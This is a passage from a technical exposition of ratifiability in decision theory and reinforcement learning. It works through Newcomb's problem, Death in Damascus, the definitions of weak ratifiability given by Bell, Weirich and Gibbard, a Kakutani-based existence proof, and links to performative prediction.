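The proof needs a way to get from single actions to whole policies, because q-values describe the effect of departing from π once, while a rival policy may depart from it at every step. Mandal uses a standard result for this, the *performance difference lemma*. Write V(π) for the expected discounted reward of π in a given MDP, and n_π′(s) for the expected discounted number of visits to state s under a rival policy π′, where a visit i steps ahead counts as γ^i of a visit. Then

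V(π′) − V(π) = Σ_s n_π′(s) × Σ_a [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] × q_π(a | s).

The inner sum is what the agent gains on average by letting π′ choose the action in s and then returning to π. The lemma adds up these gains over the states that π′ visits.

If π is strongly ratifiable on every state, its average q-value in each state is already the highest possible, so the inner sum is zero or negative everywhere. Therefore, no π′ can do better from any starting state.

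For the converse, suppose that in some state s, π sometimes takes an action whose q-value is not the highest. Let π′ be the policy that takes a best action in s and agrees with π everywhere else. The inner sum is positive in s and zero in all other states. An agent who starts in s visits it at least once, so π′ has a higher expected return from s than π does. Therefore π is not optimal from every starting state.

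In an NDP, the same argument holds inside M(π), the environment as it responds to π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable on every state exactly when it is optimal in M(π) from every starting state. Such a policy therefore does at least as well as any long-term plan for departing from it, even though the definition covers only single actions, provided the environment keeps responding to π.

The lemma compares policies within a single environment, so it doesn't show that π is optimal overall. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing with certainty earns 0 in the environment created by two-boxing with certainty, but 10 in the environment it creates itself.

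### Testing only some of the states

The definition refers to a set of states M because a policy can choose well in one part of a problem and badly in another. A small example, an ordinary MDP with a discount factor of 0.9, shows how much the choice of M can matter.

- In state s0, "stay" pays 1 and ends the process, while "go" pays 0 and leads to s1.
- In state s1, "decline" pays 0 and "accept" pays 10, and either ends the process.

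Let π stay in s0 and decline in s1. The q-value of staying is 1. The q-value of going is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, because π chooses all later actions and would decline the 10. Staying has the higher q-value, so π is strongly ratifiable on {s0}. However, π earns only 1, while the best policy goes and accepts, earning 0.9 × 10 = 9.

π fails when M is {s0, s1}, because declining in s1 has a q-value of 0 and accepting has a q-value of 10. Changing the choice in s1 to accepting also changes the result in s0, because going is then worth 9. The only policy that is strongly ratifiable on both states is the one that goes and accepts, as the equivalence with optimality requires.

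An agent who follows π never visits s1, so checking only the states she visits would not reveal the mistake. The performance difference lemma breaks down the missing reward by state. The best policy loses 1 in s0, because going is worth 1 less than staying by π's q-values. It gains 10 per visit to s1, where its discounted number of visits is 0.9. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the difference between the best policy's value of 9 and π's value of 1.

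Mandal's two kinds of stability draw the same distinction. The *global* gap weights the gain in each state by how often the deviating policy visits that state, and it is 8 for π. The *local* gap weights the gains by the current policy's visits instead, and it is zero for π because π never reaches s1.

Mandal also proves that if a single policy has a local gap of zero, no small change to it brings a first-order improvement in the environment it has induced. Let x be the probability of going and y the probability of accepting, so that the agent earns 1 − x + 9xy. Starting from x = y = 0, raising x alone loses money and raising y alone changes nothing. The agent improves on π only if it goes with some positive probability in s0 and accepts with probability above 1/9 in s1.

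The requirement on M can also be stricter than necessary for an agent with a known starting state. If staying paid 20, the policy of staying in s0 and declining in s1 would be optimal from s0, since going could yield at most 9. The policy would still fail the requirement on {s0, s1}, but it would count as performatively stable because Mandal and colleagues define stability relative to a given distribution over starting states.

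Bell and colleagues need the restriction to M because their guarantees for learning agents cover only the states that an agent visits infinitely often. In an NDP, M limits only the states in which one checks the actions. The environment still responds to the whole policy, so behaviour in a state outside M can affect the q-values inside M.

### Predicting the policy and predicting the action

All the one-state tests so far assume that the environment responds to the policy. In the more common version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead predicts the action with some fixed accuracy. An ordinary MDP can represent this version.

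This can reverse the result for one-boxing. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both actions. With the payoffs of the bandit version, the q-value is 10R for one-boxing and 5 + 10(1 − R) = 15 − 10R for two-boxing. If R is above 75%, one-boxing is better, so one-boxing with certainty passes and two-boxing with certainty fails. At 99%, the q-values are 9.9 and 5.1.

If the transparent box is worth t and a full opaque box is worth m, one-boxing is better when R exceeds ½ + t/(2m). Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that an R of 55% is enough when the opaque prize is only ten times the transparent one.

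The two models differ even when both predictors are perfect and the agent never randomises:

| Policy | Action | q-value if the predictor responds to the policy | q-value if the predictor tracks the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain one-boxing | One-box | 10 | 10 |
| Certain one-boxing | Two-box | 15 | 5 |
| Certain two-boxing | One-box | 0 | 10 |
| Certain two-boxing | Two-box | 5 | 5 |

In every model, certain one-boxing earns 10 and certain two-boxing earns 5. The models differ only in how they treat the action the agent never takes. Watching an agent who always one-boxes would therefore not reveal which model is correct, even though the verdict on her policy depends on it.

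Knowing how often the predictor is right doesn't settle the matter either. Neal describes a population in which half the people one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart and predicts each person's more likely action is right 80% of the time. But a member of the first group who knows her own policy can work out that the predictor expected her to one-box, so she can be certain that the prediction is right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes.

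With the bandit payoffs, her q-values are 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, so her policy fails. If the predictor instead achieved the same success rate by tracking each action with 80% accuracy, the values would be 8 and 7, and one-boxing with certainty would pass.

In the bandit version, the predictor's success rate depends on the agent's policy. The box is full with probability p, a rule Neal also finds in the work of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The prediction matches the action with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 for a deterministic policy and ½ for an agent who tosses a fair coin.

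When an agent randomises, the choice of model depends on whether the predictor can foresee the result. A predictor who can foresee it tracks the agent's action, while one who knows only the agent's probabilities responds to the policy. Neal imagines someone who decides to one-box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result is as good as random to her until she does the sum, but a predictor who could simulate her thoughts in enough detail might already know it.

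In Death in Damascus, the difference is just as large. If Death foresees the agent's actual destination with accuracy R, either city gives her a 1 − R chance of survival and has a q-value of 10(1 − R). Every policy then passes and earns the same. Tossing a coin helps her only if Death cannot foresee how it will land.

Writing Newcomb's problem as an MDP also treats the likely emptiness of the box as a result of taking both boxes, which a causal decision theorist would question. The q-value for two-boxing, 15 − 10R, is the conditional expectation that evidential decision theory uses. Under Skyrms's definition, two-boxing remains the only ratifiable act at 99% accuracy. So the fact that always one-boxing passes the test in the MDP is not an independent argument for one-boxing, because the model already counts the correlation as an effect of the action.

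Neal describes one case in which a causal decision theorist could accept the action-tracking model. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious if, as functionalists hold, having a mind depends only on the right kind of processing. Someone making the choice could then not tell whether she was the participant or the simulation. If she were the simulation, her choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing. For realistic predictors, who rely on statistical patterns and are much less accurate, he thinks it is rational to take both boxes.

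## Weak ratifiability and the actions it fails to rule out

Bell and colleagues also define weak ratifiability, which compares only the actions the policy uses. They need this weaker test for learning agents that stop trying other actions and so may never find out that one of them is better.

**Definition.** A policy π is weakly ratifiable on a set of states M if, for every state s in M, q_π(a | s) is the same for all actions a in the support of π in s.

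### What each version excludes

In a given state, a policy can mix a worse action with a better one, or it can omit an action that is better than any it takes. Strong ratifiability rules out both mistakes, while weak ratifiability rules out only the first.

Take an ordinary bandit problem with three actions that always pay 1, 1 and 2, whatever the policy is.

| Policy | What it earns | Weakly ratifiable? | Strongly ratifiable? |
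|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | Yes | No |
| First and second, ½ each | 1 | Yes | No |
| First and third, ½ each | 1.5 | No | No |
| First 1% of the time, third 99% | 1.99 | No | No |
| Always the third action | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Any other mixture of the first two actions is also weakly ratifiable, because both give a reward of 1 and the third is not part of the weak test. A policy that takes the third action 99% of the time is not weakly ratifiable, although it earns almost twice as much. So the fact that a policy is weakly ratifiable does not show that it earns more than one that isn't.

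Strong ratifiability implies weak ratifiability, since actions that all have the highest q-value have the same q-value. The two are equivalent for a policy that uses every action in every state of M, because no better action is left unused. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, however bad it is, since it takes only one action in each state and so there are no q-values to compare. In the two-state example above, the policy that stays in s0 and declines in s1 is weakly ratifiable on both states, even though it earns 1 when 9 is available.

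A policy π is weakly ratifiable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable in a reduced problem where each state offers only the actions π takes there. Removing the other actions doesn't change the q-values of those that remain, because the environment still responds to π and π still chooses all later actions. Since π uses every action in the reduced problem, weak and strong ratifiability coincide there. If π is deterministic, the reduced problem has only one action in each state.

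Suppose π is weakly ratifiable on every state, and π′ takes only actions that π also takes in the same state. Then each term of the sum in the performance difference lemma is zero, so π′ earns exactly as much as π in M(π). The agent can therefore neither gain nor lose by changing how often she takes the actions π already takes in each state, as long as the environment keeps responding to π.

Weak ratifiability is also less sensitive to how one models the predictor. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable whether the predictor responds to the policy or tracks the action, because the test does not depend on the value of two-boxing.

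### Four problems compared

The table lists the policies that pass each test in the three bandit problems from earlier sections and in a fourth, from Bell and colleagues, with quadratic rewards. In each row, p is the probability of the action in brackets, and the number after each policy is its reward.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable | Weakly ratifiable | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (one-boxing) | p = 0: 5 | p = 0: 5; p = 1: 10 | p = 1: 10 |
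| Death in Damascus (staying) | p = ½: 5 | p = 0: 0; p = ½: 5; p = 1: 0 | p = ½: 5 |
| Coordination game (action a) | p = 0: 1; p = ⅓: ⅔; p = 1: 2 | p = 0: 1; p = ⅓: ⅔; p = 1: 2 | p = 1: 2 |
| Quadratic example (first action) | p = 1: −24 | p = 0: −25; p = 1: −24 | p = 101/200: 0.5025 |

In a bandit problem with two actions, the weakly ratifiable policies are the two deterministic ones and any mixture that makes the q-values equal. Such a mixture uses both actions, so it is also strongly ratifiable. Weak and strong ratifiability can therefore differ only on deterministic policies. With three or more actions, they can also differ on mixtures, as in the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 2.

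In Newcomb's problem, the weak test admits the optimal policy, always one-boxing, which the strong test rejects. One-boxing passes because the agent never takes the other action. For the same reason, the weak test admits the two worst policies in Death in Damascus, in which the agent always goes where Death is waiting. The strong test rejects both, so admitting one-boxing may not count in the weak test's favour.

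### An optimal policy that fails both tests

The weak test does not always admit the optimal policy. In the quadratic example, the agent takes the first action with probability p, and the expected rewards are

- 1 − 100(p − ½)² for the first action;
- −100(p − ½)² for the second action.

Both rewards include the same penalty, which is zero for an even mixture and rises to 25 for a deterministic policy. The first action always pays 1 more than the second. The policy earns

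p × [1 − 100(p − ½)²] + (1 − p) × [−100(p − ½)²] = p − 100(p − ½)².

The derivative is 1 − 200(p − ½), which is zero at p = ½ + 1/200 = 101/200. The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. The policy then earns 0.505 − 100 × 0.005² = 0.5025.

| Probability of the first action, p | q-value of the first | q-value of the second | What the policy earns | Weakly ratifiable? | Strongly ratifiable? |
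|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | −25 | −25 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 0.505 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 0.5025 | No | No |
| 1 | −24 | −25 | −24 | Yes | Yes |

No mixture is weakly ratifiable, because the q-values differ by 1 whatever p is. The deterministic policies are automatically weakly ratifiable, and only they incur the full penalty. Always taking the first action is also strongly ratifiable, since it is the better action, but it earns 24.5025 less than the optimal policy.

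The optimal mixture is the best policy in Death in Damascus as well, yet there it passes both tests. To see the difference, consider any bandit problem with two actions whose q-values, q₁ and q₂, change smoothly with p. The policy earns V = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂, and the derivative with respect to p is

V′ = (q₁ − q₂) + [p × q₁′ + (1 − p) × q₂′].

The first bracket is the gain from taking the first action more often in a fixed environment. The second is the average effect of the environment's response. At an optimal mixture the two add up to zero, so the q-values are equal only if the second bracket is zero.

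In Death in Damascus, raising the probability of staying makes staying worse by 10 per unit and fleeing better by 10 per unit. At the optimum, the agent does each half the time, so these effects cancel and the q-values are equal. In the quadratic example, the second bracket is −200(p − ½), which is −1 at the optimum. The second action is worse by 1, but the agent keeps taking it because taking it less often would increase the penalty on both actions.

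### Weirich's weak ratifiability

Paul Weirich used "weakly ratifiable" in the 1980s for a different condition. Harper's theory makes no recommendation when no option is fully ratifiable and the agent cannot randomise, and Weirich wanted a rule for such problems. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) defines the condition and calls an option that meets it "unopposed". In *Stable and Retrievable Options*, Rabinowicz (1989) attributes the name "weakly ratifiable" to Weirich but prefers "weakly stable".

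Let EU_o(o′) be the expected utility of option o′ on the supposition that the agent chooses o. If the agent is certain that the predictor is accurate, this is simply what o′ pays when the predictor expected o. The definition has three parts:

- There is a *path of weak improvement* from o′ to o if some series of options begins with o′ and ends with o, and each option after the first is at least as good as the one before it, supposing that the agent chooses the one before it.
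- Option o′ *opposes* o if EU_o(o′) > EU_o(o) and there is no path from o′ back to o.
- An option is *unopposed* if no option opposes it.

A fully ratifiable option is always unopposed, because no alternative is better supposing the agent chooses that option. An unratifiable option can also be unopposed, if every attempt to improve on it can lead back to it. Weirich thinks an agent need not reject an option for a better one when pursuing improvements would be futile in this way.

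In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, staying and fleeing each look better once the agent settles on the other, so neither is ratifiable. Both are still unopposed, because switching to the better-looking option makes the original one look better again.

To choose between unopposed options, Weirich compares what each would be worth if the agent had been disposed to choose it and the predictor had foreseen this. Fleeing would then be worth 5, the payoff for meeting Death in Aleppo, and staying would be worth nothing, so she should flee. *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Weirich 1988) calls this quantity a "backtracking" expected utility. It resembles the quantity that evidential decision theory maximises, but Weirich uses it only after a causal test has removed the opposed options.

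The rule disagrees with Harper's in two of Skyrms's examples. In the Nice Demon case, it selects Act 2, the ratifiable act with the higher payoff, no matter how confident the agent was beforehand that the demon expected Act 1. Weirich objects that Harper relies on the agent's earlier beliefs, which are out of date once she has decided because they omit the evidence her decision provides.

In the shell game without randomising, shells 2 and 3 are unopposed although neither is ratifiable, because switching from either one to the other is an improvement. Weirich's rule selects shell 3, where the agent will find $20, over the ratifiable shell, which holds 10 cents. He grants that intuitions about such problems are disputable and notes that the philosopher Ellery Eells has the opposite intuition about a similar case.

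Weirich also proves that every finite problem has at least one unopposed option. The proof starts with any option, o₁. If some option o₂ opposes it, the proof moves to o₂, and so on. The series can never return to an earlier option. There is no path from o₂ to o₁, since o₂ opposes o₁. If o₃ opposes o₂, there is no path from o₃ to o₁ either, because one more step would extend that path to o₂, which o₃ opposes. With finitely many options, the series must stop at an option that nothing opposes. The proof doesn't require randomising, but it relies on a condition loose enough that a cycle of improvements is acceptable.

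### The two definitions in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing satisfies Definition 4, the weak definition of Bell and colleagues given above, but not Weirich's condition. Two-boxing is better by 5 on either supposition, so no path leads from it back to one-boxing, and it opposes one-boxing. The results differ because only Weirich's condition covers the action that the agent leaves unused.

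The conditions can also differ in the other direction, so neither implies the other. Suppose the agent in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus has a third option, a device that sends her to Damascus 60% of the time and to Aleppo otherwise, and Death responds to these probabilities. Using the device is not weakly ratifiable under Definition 4, since staying has a q-value of 4 and fleeing has a q-value of 6. But it is unopposed in Weirich's sense, because only fleeing looks better than the device once she settles on the device, and the device looks better again once she settles on fleeing.

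### The conflict with dominance

Rabinowicz objects that Weirich's principle conflicts with dominance, the condition that one should not choose an option when another is better in every state. The conflict can arise only with more than two options, because with two the dominating option is better on every supposition, so no path leads back to the dominated one.

A third option can provide the missing path. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can also decline both boxes and take a fixed prize of 6, and that an accurate predictor leaves the opaque box empty only if he expects the agent to take both boxes.

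| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Predictor expected the agent to accept the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two-boxing | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepting the prize | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Two-boxing still pays 5 more than one-boxing in every column. But if the agent settles on two-boxing, the prize is better, and if she settles on the prize, one-boxing is better. This creates a path from two-boxing back to one-boxing, so two-boxing no longer opposes one-boxing. All three options are now unopposed. When the predictor foresees the agent's choice, one-boxing pays 10, two-boxing pays 5 and the prize pays 6, so Weirich's rule now recommends one-boxing.

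This is awkward for Weirich in particular, because he gives causal efficacy priority and his rule favours two-boxing in the original problem. Offering a prize that the agent doesn't take reverses the recommendation, although it doesn't change how one-boxing compares with two-boxing. An evidential decision theorist would be happy with the result, but would also have one-boxed without the prize.

If the agent can randomise and the predictor samples one action from her policy, the only strongly ratifiable policy two-boxes with probability 0.9 and accepts the prize with probability 0.1. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.1, so two-boxing is worth 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 6, the same as the prize, and one-boxing is worth 1. This policy never takes a dominated action, but it earns 6, while always one-boxing would earn 10.

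Rabinowicz proves that replacing weak stability with the somewhat more demanding "moderate" stability removes the conflict with dominance. He does not think this rescues the approach. In his view, an agent who heeds any demand for stability engages in "wishful acting", and every such demand conflicts with *indifference*, the condition that two actions are equally choiceworthy if they would lead to the same outcome in every state.

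A choice between three buttons illustrates the second conflict. The left and right buttons always pay the same as each other, and an accurate predictor has again foreseen the choice.

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right | Predictor expected middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Press right | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Press middle | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Pressing right is fully ratifiable because, supposing the agent presses right, no button pays more than 5. Pressing left is not even unopposed because, supposing the agent presses left, the middle button pays 6, and an agent who settles on the middle button has no reason to leave it. Weirich's rule selects right and rules out left, although replacing one with the other could never change the agent's payoff. Definition 4 accepts left, right and any mixture of the two, but it also accepts the middle button, which pays only 1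 when predicted.

Rabinowicz proposes replacing the demand for stability with a demand for "retrievability", a related property that respects both dominance and indifference. An option can have either retrievability or full stability without the other, and either one makes it moderately stable. In 1985 he still thought stability should carry some weight in a decision, but he withdrew that view in 1988.

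Weirich later developed the idea in another form, the "self-supporting" option, which Peterson describes in *Collective Rationality*, a review of Weirich's 2010 book of the same name. Every decision problem has a self-supporting option. Every self-ratifying option is self-supporting, but some self-supporting options are not self-ratifying. Weirich takes self-support to be necessary for rational choice by ideal agents in ideal circumstances. Peterson mentions no reply to the objection from dominance. He questions whether ratifiability needs to be relaxed, since one might instead hold that agents can make genuinely random choices.

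### Gibbard's weakly self-ratifying strategies

A third use of "weakly" is easy to confuse with both of these. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) calls a strategy *weakly* self-ratifying if it seems tied for best with other strategies to an agent who knows she is adopting it. The even mixture in Death in Damascus is an example. In the terms of Bell and colleagues, such a strategy is strongly ratifiable, and "weakly" refers to the tie.

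Gibbard's example is a smoker who enjoys smoking but wants to avoid cancer. Smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless in this situation. The higher the chance of smoking she gives herself, the more likely she is to have the gene. Let x be both her chance of smoking and the probability that she has the gene, and let smoking be worth 1 − 4x and abstaining 0. Smoking and abstaining are equally good at x = ¼, and smoking with this probability is the only self-ratifying strategy. Always smoking and never smoking are weakly ratifiable under Definition 4, but neither is self-ratifying in Gibbard's sense, because smoking is worth −3 to someone certain to smoke and 1 to someone certain to abstain, while abstaining is worth 0 to both.

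Gibbard finds it strange that once the smoker adopts x = ¼, every other probability of smoking seems just as good to her, yet if she adopted any of the others, it would no longer seem best. He uses the example to argue that this puzzle can arise without a rational opponent, whenever an agent's choice of strategy is evidence about something her actions cannot affect.

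## Whether a ratifiable policy exists and how good it is

Each of the NDPs above has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, that policy exists only because the agent can randomise and Death responds gradually to her probabilities. Bell and colleagues prove that these two features always suffice, so every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. Such a policy can still be poor, and in one of their examples it is the worst available.

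### The case of two actions

For a bandit problem with two actions, the proof is short. Let p be the probability of the first action, and let D(p) be the first action's q-value minus the second's.

- If D(0) is zero or negative, always taking the second action passes the test.
- If D(1) is zero or positive, always taking the first action passes.
- If neither holds, D is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. A continuous function cannot go from positive to negative without reaching zero, so some mixture makes the q-values equal, and that mixture passes.

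In Newcomb's problem, with one-boxing as the first action, D is −5 whatever the probability of one-boxing, so always two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, D falls from 10 to −10 as the probability of staying rises, and it is zero when that probability is ½.

### The general proof

**Theorem.** Every continuous NDP has a policy that is strongly ratifiable on every state.

With more actions or states, the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for functions that assign a *set* of points to each point, because there is no longer a single difference to follow from positive to negative.

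**Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.** Let X be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in Euclidean space, and let Φ assign a subset Φ(x) of X to each x in X. If every Φ(x) is non-empty and convex, and Φ has a closed graph, then some x in X belongs to Φ(x).

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Φ has a closed graph if y belongs to Φ(x) whenever x_i approaches x, y_i approaches y, and each y_i belongs to Φ(x_i).

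1. **Fix the response.** For each policy π, hold the environment's response to π fixed. This leaves the ordinary MDP M(π).
2. **Collect the best policies.** Let Φ(π) be the set of policies that are optimal in M(π) from every starting state. This set need not include π. In Newcomb's problem, it contains only the policy of always two-boxing, whatever π is.
3. **Check the set of policies.** A policy is a list of probabilities that are at least zero and add up to 1 in each state. These lists form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set.
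4. **Check that Φ(π) is non-empty.** Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state.
5. **Check that Φ(π) is convex.** A policy belongs to Φ(π) exactly when, in every state, it uses only actions that are best for an agent who acts optimally afterwards. If two policies meet this condition, so does any average of their action probabilities.
6. **Check the closed graph.** Suppose π_i approaches π, λ_i approaches λ, and each λ_i belongs to Φ(π_i). In M(π_i), λ_i earns at least as much as any rival μ from any starting state. Because the NDP is continuous, both sides of this comparison approach the corresponding values in M(π). So λ earns at least as much as μ in M(π), and λ belongs to Φ(π).
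7. **Interpret the fixed point.** By Kakutani's theorem, some π belongs to Φ(π). This policy is optimal, from every starting state, in the environment that responds to it. As the performance difference lemma showed, that is the same as being strongly ratifiable on every state.

Step 5 needs the phrase "from every starting state", as the two-state example above shows if the discount factor is 0.9 and staying in s0 gives a reward of 9. For an agent who starts in s0, staying there and declining in s1 is worth 9. Going to s1 and accepting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so both policies are optimal from s0. But their even average is worth only ½ × 9 + ½ × 0.9 × 5 = 6.75, because it sometimes goes to s1 and then declines.

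Mandal and colleagues met this obstacle because they define stability for a given distribution over starting states. They worked with *occupancy measures*, which record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. When the environment is fixed, total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so the optimal occupancy measures form a convex set. They then used Kakutani's theorem to prove that a stable solution exists, assuming that rewards and transitions change at most in proportion to changes in the occupancy measure.

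### A Death who goes to the likelier city

Without continuity, there may be no strongly ratifiable policy. Suppose Death knows the agent's probability d of staying in Damascus and goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be, choosing Damascus if the two are equally likely. Surviving is still worth 10.

| Probability of staying, d | Death goes to | q-value of staying | q-value of fleeing | What the policy earns |
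|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aleppo | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | Aleppo | 10 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | Damascus | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | Damascus | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If d is at least ½, fleeing is the only best action, so a strongly ratifiable policy would have to flee every time, which would make d 0. If d is below ½, staying is the only best action, so the policy would have to stay every time, which would make d 1. Both cases contradict the assumed value of d, so no strongly ratifiable policy exists.

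The proof fails at step 6. Always staying is the best reply to every policy with d just below ½, but it is not a best reply to d = ½.

This problem has a unique optimal policy, d = ½, which earns the agent 5. That policy isn't even weakly ratifiable, because the payoffs of staying and fleeing differ by 10. The only weakly ratifiable policies are always staying and always fleeing, and both earn nothing.

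Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a strongly ratifiable policy to exist. If Death tossed a fair coin when the cities were equally likely, his response would still be discontinuous at d = ½, but staying and fleeing would each be worth 5 there, so the even mixture would be strongly ratifiable.

The even mixture also passes if Death has to estimate d by running the agent's policy an odd number of times and going where most of the runs end. His response is then continuous, but it can be very steep. With 1,001 runs, if the agent stays 52% of the time, Death goes to Damascus with a probability of about 90%, so fleeing is worth about 9 and staying about 1. A strongly ratifiable policy exists, but small errors in her probabilities put her far from passing the test.

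### The Mean Demon and the cost of randomising

The existence theorem also assumes that the agent can choose any probabilities she likes. Skyrms describes a case in which she can't. A Mean Demon has predicted whether she will choose Act 1 or Act 2. If he is right, she loses 50 for choosing Act 1 or 100 for choosing Act 2. If he is wrong, she loses nothing.

| | Supposing Act 1 is chosen | Supposing Act 2 is chosen |
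|---|---|---|
| Utility of Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Utility of Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Whichever act she settles on, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. If she could randomise and the demon sampled his prediction from her policy, the q-values would be −50p for Act 1 and −100(1 − p) for Act 2, where p is the probability of Act 1. These are equal at p = ⅔, where both are about −33.3. That mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it is also optimal.

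Skyrms arrives at ⅔ without a randomising device, and the number describes his agent's uncertainty about her own choice. She knows that she will maximise expected utility but not how she will break ties. The only belief consistent with this is a probability of ⅔ that the demon predicted Act 1 and that she will choose it.

He doubts that one may simply add random strategies to the list of options. Randomising might cost so much that either pure act would be preferable. The demon might also foresee that the agent will randomise, or even foresee the result. He thinks nobody is entitled to assume that a ratifiable act exists.

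Halpern made the necessary assumptions precise. Consider the mixed act "a with probability α, otherwise b". He requires that:

- **randomising is free**, so that in every state the mixed act leads to the outcome of a with probability α and to the outcome of b with probability 1 − α;
- **randomising is no evidence in itself**, so that Pr(s | mixed act) = α × Pr(s | a) + (1 − α) × Pr(s | b) for every state s.

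With finitely many states and pure acts, these conditions guarantee that some pure or mixed act is ratifiable. Halpern's proof also uses Kakutani's theorem, applying it to a function that assigns to each act A the acts that would be best supposing the agent performs A.

He shows with an example that free randomising does not guarantee a ratifiable act. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, and the agent picks one. The predictor fills the blue box if he expects her to pick red, and the red box if he expects her to pick blue *or to randomise*. Randomising is therefore strong evidence that the money is in the red box, so an agent who randomises would do better to pick red for certain. Whichever box she settles on, the other looks better, so no act is ratifiable.

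Halpern's condition on evidence is stricter than continuity. Suppose the agent's policy chooses Damascus with probability d, and Death runs the policy three times and goes where most of the runs end. Death then goes to Damascus with probability 3d² − 2d³, which is 0.648 when d is 0.6. Halpern's condition would require 0.6, so Halpern's theorem does not cover this case. The theorem of Bell and colleagues does, because the probability varies continuously with d.

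The two approaches also give different results if the agent facing the Mean Demon must pay a fee c whenever her policy randomises. For Halpern, the mixture with p = ⅔ is then unratifiable for any positive c, because she can deviate to choosing Act 1 outright, which would do just as well against the demon and avoid the fee. In an NDP, she can replace only the action her policy has selected, and the fee is part of the environment's response to that policy. It therefore lowers both q-values by c, and the mixture remains ratifiable even if c exceeds 16⅔ and she would earn more by always choosing Act 1.

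Harper regarded problems without a ratifiable act as pathological. Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes mental effort and a penalty for it is therefore plausible. He points out that rock-paper-scissors champions clearly don't choose uniformly at random.

If the demon can foresee the result of randomising, an MDP that tracks the action gives q-values of −50 for Act 1 and −100 for Act 2. The policy of always choosing Act 1 is then ratifiable, although neither act is ratifiable by Skyrms's definition.

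### Copies and opponents who see the policy

The strongly ratifiable policies against a copy are those of the symmetric Nash equilibria, as the coordination game illustrated. The action probabilities of a copy that draws its action from π vary continuously with π, so the existence theorem implies that every finite symmetric two-player game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

Asymmetric equilibria have no counterpart among ratifiable policies. In Death in Damascus, the agent's payoffs are the same as if she won 10 for ending up in a different city from her copy. Two people with separate policies could each get 10 by agreeing that one stays and the other flees. Two copies share a policy, so they can get at most 5 each on average.

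Bell and colleagues also consider a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees π and plays one of his best responses, or a mixture of them. They state that π can then be ratifiable only if it is a *maximin* strategy, meaning one that guarantees the highest possible worst-case payoff. To see why, write u(π, β) for the agent's expected payoff against a reply β, and v(π) for her worst-case payoff. Suppose π is strongly ratifiable and the opponent's reply to it is β. For any other policy π′,

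v(π′) ≤ u(π′, β) ≤ u(π, β) = v(π).

The first inequality holds because v(π′) is the worst-case payoff of π′. The second holds because π uses only actions that are best against β. The final equality holds because β is a best response to π in a zero-sum game, so it gives the agent the lowest payoff possible under π.

Against this opponent, a policy always earns its worst-case payoff, so the maximin policies are also the optimal ones. Strong ratifiability therefore guarantees optimality here, though not in general. An optimal policy need not be ratifiable, however. For example, the Death who goes to the likelier city is an opponent of this type, and d = ½ is the maximin policy. It is not ratifiable because he breaks the tie in favour of Damascus, which makes fleeing better.

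### Stable and optimal models in performative prediction

*Performative prediction* is prediction that influences what it predicts. For example, a school might give extra help to students whom a model predicts will drop out, which could change how many graduate. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines two properties of models, neither of which implies the other. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from deploying it, no other model has a lower expected loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data that results from its own deployment.

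*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality nobody can refute using the data it induces. Always two-boxing in Newcomb's problem has the same property, since data gathered while the predictor expects two-boxing would never show that another action is better.

In reinforcement learning, performative stability is close to strong ratifiability, but it depends on the distribution over starting states. A policy that is strongly ratifiable on every state is performatively stable for every such distribution. A performatively stable policy is strongly ratifiable on the states it has some chance of visiting, since otherwise a better choice there would increase its expected reward, but not necessarily on other states. The two properties coincide in bandit problems and whenever every state has a positive starting probability.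 Neither property corresponds to weak ratifiability, because both allow comparisons with unused alternatives.

The strongly ratifiable policy in the existence theorem is an equilibrium of the kind that Mandal and colleagues study. They mention the work of Bell and colleagues but say that it leads to no notion of equilibrium, because the environment depends on the policy non-deterministically. That reason seems insufficient. The outcomes in an NDP are random, but the policy fully determines their probabilities, and the definition of M(π) requires only that.

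Stable predictions can likewise fail to exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss an example in which a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The true value is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. The optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼, but no prediction is stable. If the model is repeatedly refitted to the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

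### Drawing a policy at random

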